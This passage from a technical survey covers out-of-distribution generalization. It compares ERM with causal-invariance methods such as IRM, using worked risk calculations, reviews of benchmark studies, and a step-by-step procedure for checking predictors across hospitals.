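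As before, a stable proxy for the confounder can improve on the causal function. Let $X_2 = H + n$, where $n$ is standard normal noise and $A$ does not influence $X_2$. With $g(X_1) = X_1$, the causal function has risk 2, and the predictor $X_1 + X_2/2$ has risk 1.5, however far $A$ shifts.

*Boosted Control Functions* (2023) develops a nonlinear predictor based on the control function approach and proves that it is worst-case optimal when environments differ only through observed variables such as $A$. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the data to determine this predictor. This can be possible even when the data do not determine $g$. The guarantee does not cover changes in the confounding itself, such as the change in $c$ in the earlier poverty example.

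### Beyond the range of the training inputs

Suppose all training exposures lie between 0 and 3, and average severity equals exposure in this range. Beyond 3, severity might continue to rise or level off. For a patient with an exposure of 10, the average severity is 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. A prediction of 6.5 is wrong by 3.5 either way, and any other prediction is wrong by more in one of the two cases. Every method therefore has an additional worst-case squared error of at least 12.25 for such patients. More data or environments would not reduce this error if their exposures also lay between 0 and 3.

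Christiansen and colleagues make the same argument for their models with a hidden variable. If interventions push the inputs outside the training range, another model may match all the training data but have a different causal function outside that range. They prove that generalization is possible if any two functions in the assumed class that agree on the training range also agree on the new one. The new distribution can then be arbitrarily far from the training distribution.

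Linear functions and polynomials of fixed degree satisfy this condition if the inputs vary enough in training, but neural networks in general do not. Even when the condition holds, extrapolation magnifies estimation errors. For example, an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of $X_1^3$ changes the prediction by 10 at an exposure of 10. A weaker assumption gives a range instead of an exact answer. If severity never falls as exposure rises, and never rises faster than exposure does, the average severity at an exposure of 10 is between 3 and 10.

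The same reasoning applies to inputs that the model should ignore. The predictor at the start of this section ignored the dose up to 10 and used it above 10, and no training data could rule this out. In a linear model, an input with no weight inside the training range also has none outside it, but for a nonlinear model the analyst has to justify this as an additional assumption.

The table lists the assumptions behind each result, with an example of what can happen when one of them fails.

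| Assumptions | Guarantee | Counterexample when an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing and linear general position (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Invariance in training carries over to all environments | The ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues for nonlinear models |
| Finitely many inputs and labels, probabilities analytic in a parameter (Kamath and colleagues) | Almost any two environments reveal all fully invariant predictors | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the running example, where the inputs are continuous |
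| Causes determine the label up to fixed noise, joint support overlap (Ahuja and colleagues) | ERM and IRM are both ideal | $X_1 + 0.5X_2 > 0.75$ when $X_2$ can be 3 |
| Overlap for the causes only, spurious features linear in the causes plus noise, known label noise (Ahuja and colleagues) | The information bottleneck gives the ideal predictor | Exposures of 1.5 when training has none between 1 and 2 |
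| Training invariances hold everywhere, training covers all values of the causes (Toyota and Fukumizu) | Exact IRM is ideal | A second drug that every training hospital prescribes in the same way |
| No hidden confounders, exponential family, enough environments (Lu and colleagues) | Recovery of the latent variables and an ideal predictor | Rotated normal variables, if the environments do not differ |
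| Any use of the changing variables breaks the shared property (Yao and colleagues) | Recovery of the unchanged block | $X_2 - 3X_1$ for $a = 1$ and $a = 2$ |
| Fixed invertible equations, no hidden common causes, all noise terms change (Montagna and Locatello) | Three environments determine the graph and equations | The running example violates the assumptions, as the equation for the dose changes |
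| Environments differ only through observed exogenous variables (*Boosted Control Functions*) | Worst-case optimality with hidden confounding | $X_1 + X_2/2$ loses its advantage if $X_2$ stops tracking $H$ |
| Functions that agree on the training range agree beyond it (Christiansen and colleagues) | Generalization outside the training range | Severity that levels off at an exposure of 3 |

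## Testing the choice on real data

The assumptions behind these guarantees are hard to verify, so researchers have also compared the methods directly on data from new environments. ERM usually does at least as well as the specialised methods. But in many of these tests the spurious associations barely changed, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare in a hospital where those associations change substantially.

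### What the comparisons found

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen methods on DomainBed, a collection of seven existing image datasets with environments such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. With the same network and amount of tuning, no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Some of the earlier advantages over ERM may therefore have come from tuning it poorly. The study dates from 2020, and its networks are small by today's standards.

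*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the choice of inputs as well as the choice of method. Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the inputs by hand using published research. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences the input. A larger set, the arguably causal inputs, also included those whose influence on the label is only plausible or runs both ways.

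The diabetes task, for example, has 25 inputs, and its environments are racial groups. Four inputs are causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking). The 17 arguably causal inputs include these four, obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure, are effects of diabetes. For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model, tuned them on data from the training environments and measured their accuracy in new ones.

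| Result (allowing for error bars) | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All inputs gave the highest accuracy, in training environments and in new ones | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal inputs mostly predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all inputs than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the label to the causal inputs raised accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |
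| IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models with arguably causal inputs | 8 of 8 |
| Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause | 1 of 6 |

The only exception was the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Some models for this task did better in new environments without the input for the skill being tested. That input is almost certainly a cause of the label, so the exception does not favour causal predictors either.

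The result for effects of the label is surprising, because models using only these inputs predicted no better than a constant in any of the five tasks. But an input that doesn't help on its own can still improve predictions when combined with others. In the simulated model of Zuo and Wang, the proxy $X_2 = H - X_1 + n$ is uncorrelated with the label $Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon$, yet adding it to $X_1$ lowers the risk from 2 to 1.5. Something similar may have happened in these tasks.

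Nastl and Hardt stress that their results contradict the idea that typical tabular data satisfy the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. The causal sets were often tiny. In the two intensive care tasks they contained 5 of 7,491 inputs, so these models lacked most of the relevant causes. The theorems also concern the worst environment that could occur, whereas each task tests only the new environments in its dataset.

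To explain why ERM succeeds, Nastl and Hardt observe that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift. It can be false when the weights also depend on the label. Suppose 60% of the patients with certain inputs are sick, so the best classification for them is "sick". In a hospital with half as many sick patients of this kind and the same number of healthy ones, only 43% are sick, so the best classification is "healthy".

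Methods designed around causal inputs can also benefit from other variables. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a neural network for intensive care data that uses only direct causes of the outcome, and proves that this network is worst-case optimal under interventions on the inputs. A version that used every variable still did better, and it beat IRM and V-REx in most cases.

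### Whether the tests contain harmful shifts

A benchmark can show an advantage for invariance only if relying on the spurious feature worsens predictions in its test environments. In the running example, the ERM solution for a single hospital with $a = 1$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$. It performs better than the invariant predictor in every new hospital with $a$ between about 0.38 and 2.62. If all the test hospitals fall in this range, ERM performs better on the benchmark, even though the association between dose and severity varies across hospitals.

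We can detect such a benchmark by comparing several models. The table shows predictors with different weights on the dose, each with the best matching weight on $X_1$ for $a = 1$.

| Weight on the dose | Risk at $a=1$ (training) | Risk at $a=0.8$ | Risk at $a=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.50 |

If the test hospital has $a = 0.8$, the models that do better in training also do better in the test. When performance is measured by accuracy instead of risk, researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because a plot of test accuracy against training accuracy shows a rising line. At $a = -1$, the models that do better in training do worse in the test.

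*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Salaudeen et al. (2024) had described the condition in a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The spurious correlation has to reverse in the test environment, or its signal has to become weak enough relative to the noise. In the running example, ERM does worse than the invariant predictor whenever $a$ is below 0.38.

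Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used benchmarks and found accuracy on the line in most of them. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It also found harmful spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a text dataset of 2 million online comments. The audit's results undermine the use of these benchmarks as evidence against invariance, but they are not evidence for invariance. Keeping only the datasets where spurious features do harm lets researchers test whether a method works when it is needed, but not how often it is needed.

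Averages can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line fails. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and the examples within a group shared recognisable features. Such a search will tend to find some exceptions by chance, so one should confirm a suspicious group on models not used in the search.

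The opposite error is also possible, because a broken line doesn't always mean the environment has changed in a harmful way. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that on a set of satellite images, models with higher accuracy in the training environment did worse in the new one when the labels contained errors and the networks had memorised them. When the labels were clean, or training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors, accuracy in the two environments rose together as usual.

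Few datasets have both a reversed correlation and a new test environment. *Spawrious* (2023) introduces a benchmark with both and compares it with older ones. Waterbirds contains a spurious correlation but no unseen environment. A satellite-image dataset from WILDS has unseen environments (later years), but the training correlations do not reverse in them. Coloured MNIST has both, but it is artificial. Salaudeen and Chiou recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change many associations at once.

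Where the correlation reverses, specialised methods can beat ERM, though not always by much. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments with artificial correlations in clinical data. The gains over ERM became significant only when the correlation was extreme and flipped in the test environment, where ERM did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods performed far worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation. This matches IRM's results on coloured MNIST.

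Large pretrained models make the tests harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that datasets collected from the whole web may already contain the supposedly new environments. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on web images after removing those in the same style as the test images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles depended on having seen similar images in training. Good results for a pretrained model on sketches therefore do not show how it would handle images from a scanner whose images are not on the web. To limit this leakage, Yu et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, suggest starting from weights that a network learned without labels.

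### Why ERM often wins

Mild shifts are one explanation, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with exact numbers. The label is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + e$, and it has two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$, each equal to $Y$ plus noise. Both causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. The new environment adds a constant $t$ to each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, while the equation for $X_4$ stays the same. The risks are then

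$$R(X_1,X_2,X_3,X_4) = \frac13 + \frac{t^2}{9}, \qquad R(X_1,X_2,X_4) = \frac12, \qquad R(X_1,X_2) = 1$$

Using all the inputs is best when $t$ is below 1.22, and it beats using only the causes when $t$ is below 2.45. If ERM succeeds because the shifts are mild, its lead should shrink as the test environments move further from the training ones, and it should eventually fall behind.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the strength of models with many inputs to shifting confounders, and Zuo and Wang attribute it to proxies for unobserved causes. In both cases, even the regression on the observed causes can change between environments, whereas it stays fixed under mild shifts when all common causes are observed. A second check is to record the suspected hidden cause and refit the model. In Zuo and Wang's simulated model, the weight on the proxy falls to zero once the hidden cause $H$ is among the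 inputs. A variable that the label causes would keep some weight, because it also carries information about the noise in the label.

In many image datasets, people assigned the labels by looking at the images, so the inputs may contain no effects of the label for IRM to remove. Researchers can test whether this explains ERM's success on the benchmark by obtaining a second set of labels that does not depend on the image, such as biopsy results for the same patients. If models for the annotators' labels agree across hospitals and models for the biopsy results do not, the source of the labels explains ERM's success. With annotators' labels, more data should also remove most of ERM's remaining errors in new environments, as long as the training data cover the same kinds of image.

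The remaining explanations are that the invariance method may have too few environments or may not find the solution to its optimization problem. We can distinguish these two cases using a predictor we know to be good, such as a network trained on grey images for coloured MNIST. We compare its penalized training loss with that of the predictor IRM returned.

- If the good predictor has the lower loss, the optimizer failed to find it. In the earlier example with exposure as the only input and $\lambda = 10$, gradient descent stopped at a penalized loss of 1.97, although the right predictor has a loss of 1.
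- If the returned predictor has the lower loss, better optimization will not help. This happened with the false predictor $(-0.5, 0.5)$ when three quarters of the data came from $a = 2$. The remedy there is another environment, or a stricter test of invariance.

An additional environment has to differ from the existing ones in a relevant way. Kostin and colleagues show this with two training environments that differ only in the mean of $X_1$. Every set of inputs that contains $X_1$ passes the invariance test, so invariant causal prediction returns $X_1$ alone. In the new environment, this predictor has a risk of $2 + t^2$ because it doesn't account for the shift in $X_2$. IRM keeps all four inputs because their relationship with the label is the same in both training environments, and its risk also grows with $t^2$.

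*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a similar result for coloured MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label is 90% and 80% in two environments and $-90$% in a third. Adding an environment with a correlation of 70% left a large gap between the worst environment and the typical one. Adding one with a correlation of $-80$% closed most of the gap for all the standard methods tested.

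The same happens with ERM in the running example. Trained on $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, it has a risk of 3.12 at $a = -1$. Adding a third training hospital with $a = 3$ lowers the risk only to 2.73, while adding one with $a = -0.8$ lowers it to 1.50. Data from an environment where the association reverses can therefore help more than changing the method.

Several of these causes can operate at once. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a model's error into components that show, for example, whether the features are invariant in the training environments but not in the new one.

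### A procedure for one's own data

Suppose an analyst has data on 500 patients from each of three hospitals in the running example, with $a = 0.5$, $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, but does not know the structural model.

The analyst first fits a separate model in each hospital and compares the coefficients, including the intercepts. With both inputs, the weights are about $(0.8, 0.4)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$. The standard errors are below 0.05, so the differences are real. With exposure $X_1$ alone, the slope is about 1 in each hospital, so $X_1$ is a candidate for an invariant predictor. If there are many candidate sets of inputs, some will have coefficients that match across hospitals by chance, so the analyst should choose a candidate on one part of the data and test it on another. A neural network's weights are not comparable between training runs, so the analyst can keep the features fixed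 and refit only the last layer in each hospital.

Next, the analyst compares the candidate's risk and residual variance across hospitals. For $X_1$, both are close to 1 everywhere, with a standard error of 0.06. The residual variance excludes the average error, so a difference between hospitals in the risk but not in the residual variance suggests a shift in the average severity. With only 50 patients per hospital, the standard error of each variance would be 0.2, and a hospital with a true value of 1.3 might well go unnoticed. Confidence intervals for the differences are therefore more informative than a test that finds no significant difference.

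The third step is to leave out each hospital in turn and test the models on it, especially the most extreme one. The analyst must choose all settings, including the strength of any invariance penalty, without using the omitted hospital. Yu et al. warn that in studies with a single test environment, researchers may have chosen the settings with the help of the test data, and they recommend testing on several environments. In the example, ERM fitted to the other two hospitals has the following risks:

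| Omitted hospital | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Exposure alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ERM does better in all three comparisons, both on average and in the worst case. Yet when fitted to all three hospitals, it has a risk of 2.67 in a new hospital with $a = -1$. No amount of data from these three hospitals could reveal this, because dose and severity are positively associated in all of them.

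Testing on more hospitals helps only gradually. Suppose ten hospitals are sampled at random from those where the model will be used, and none shows a reversed association. At the 95% confidence level, up to 26% of all the hospitals where it will be used could still have one. If the new hospital is in a country with different prescribing rules, the sample does not support even this limit.

Finally, the analyst compares ERM and the invariant predictor with an intermediate model, such as one fitted by anchor regression or by IRM with a moderate penalty. A simpler way to get one is to halve ERM's weight on the dose and refit the weight on the exposure.

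| Predictor | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ | $a=-1$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM $(0.57, 0.37)$ | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
| Half the weight on the dose $(0.78, 0.19)$ | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.60 |
| Invariant $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intermediate model keeps three quarters of ERM's average advantage in the training hospitals, but only about a third of its disadvantage at $a = -1$. It is attractive if a reversal is possible but unlikely. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the last column matters most, and the analyst has to fill it in using knowledge of how doctors prescribe the drug.

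The results of these steps can support a choice, but each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The model with all inputs has the same coefficients everywhere | ERM is a reasonable choice for similar environments | That no association will change, as with a second drug that all the training hospitals prescribe alike |
| The full model's coefficients differ, but a candidate's coefficients and residual variances agree | The candidate captures a fixed relationship | That the agreement is not a coincidence, or that it extends to new environments |
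| A candidate's coefficients agree but its residual variances differ | The label is noisier in some environments, or the candidate is false | Which of the two is true |
| No candidate has matching coefficients | A hidden cause, a label that causes the inputs, or a curved relationship fitted with a straight line | Which of these is present |
| ERM wins in every omitted environment | The observed shifts are too mild to make spurious features harmful | That ERM is safe under a reversal |
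| The invariant predictor wins only in the most extreme environment | The choice depends on how likely such environments are | How extreme new environments will be |
| Every model fails in one environment | The label has changed its meaning, or the inputs are outside the training range | That invariance would fail in other environments |

A few labelled patients from the new hospital are often enough to decide which predictor to use. Kostin and colleagues study this choice for linear predictors that use different subsets of the inputs. They prove that when the better of two predictors has a low enough risk, the number of labels needed to benefit from it is proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two risks in the new environment. No method can reliably benefit with fewer labels. Their method also requires a minimum number of labels that grows with the number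 of inputs. If none of the candidates is good enough, it uses a model trained only on the new data.

Choosing between the two predictors takes fewer labelled patients when their risks differ more. In the running example at $a = -1$, the ERM solution $(0.4, 0.4)$ has a risk of 3.12 and the invariant predictor has a risk of 1. About 12 labelled patients are enough for the expected difference in average loss to exceed two standard errors. At $a = 0.5$ the risks are 0.96 and 1, and the same comparison would take about 3,200 patients, but choosing the wrong predictor would increase the risk by only 0.04.

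This approach can also work when no invariant predictor is available. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others in data with many hidden influences, and invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the inputs. They therefore fitted a model to each of the 512 possible subsets on data from the training environments, then used labelled examples from the new environment to help choose among them.
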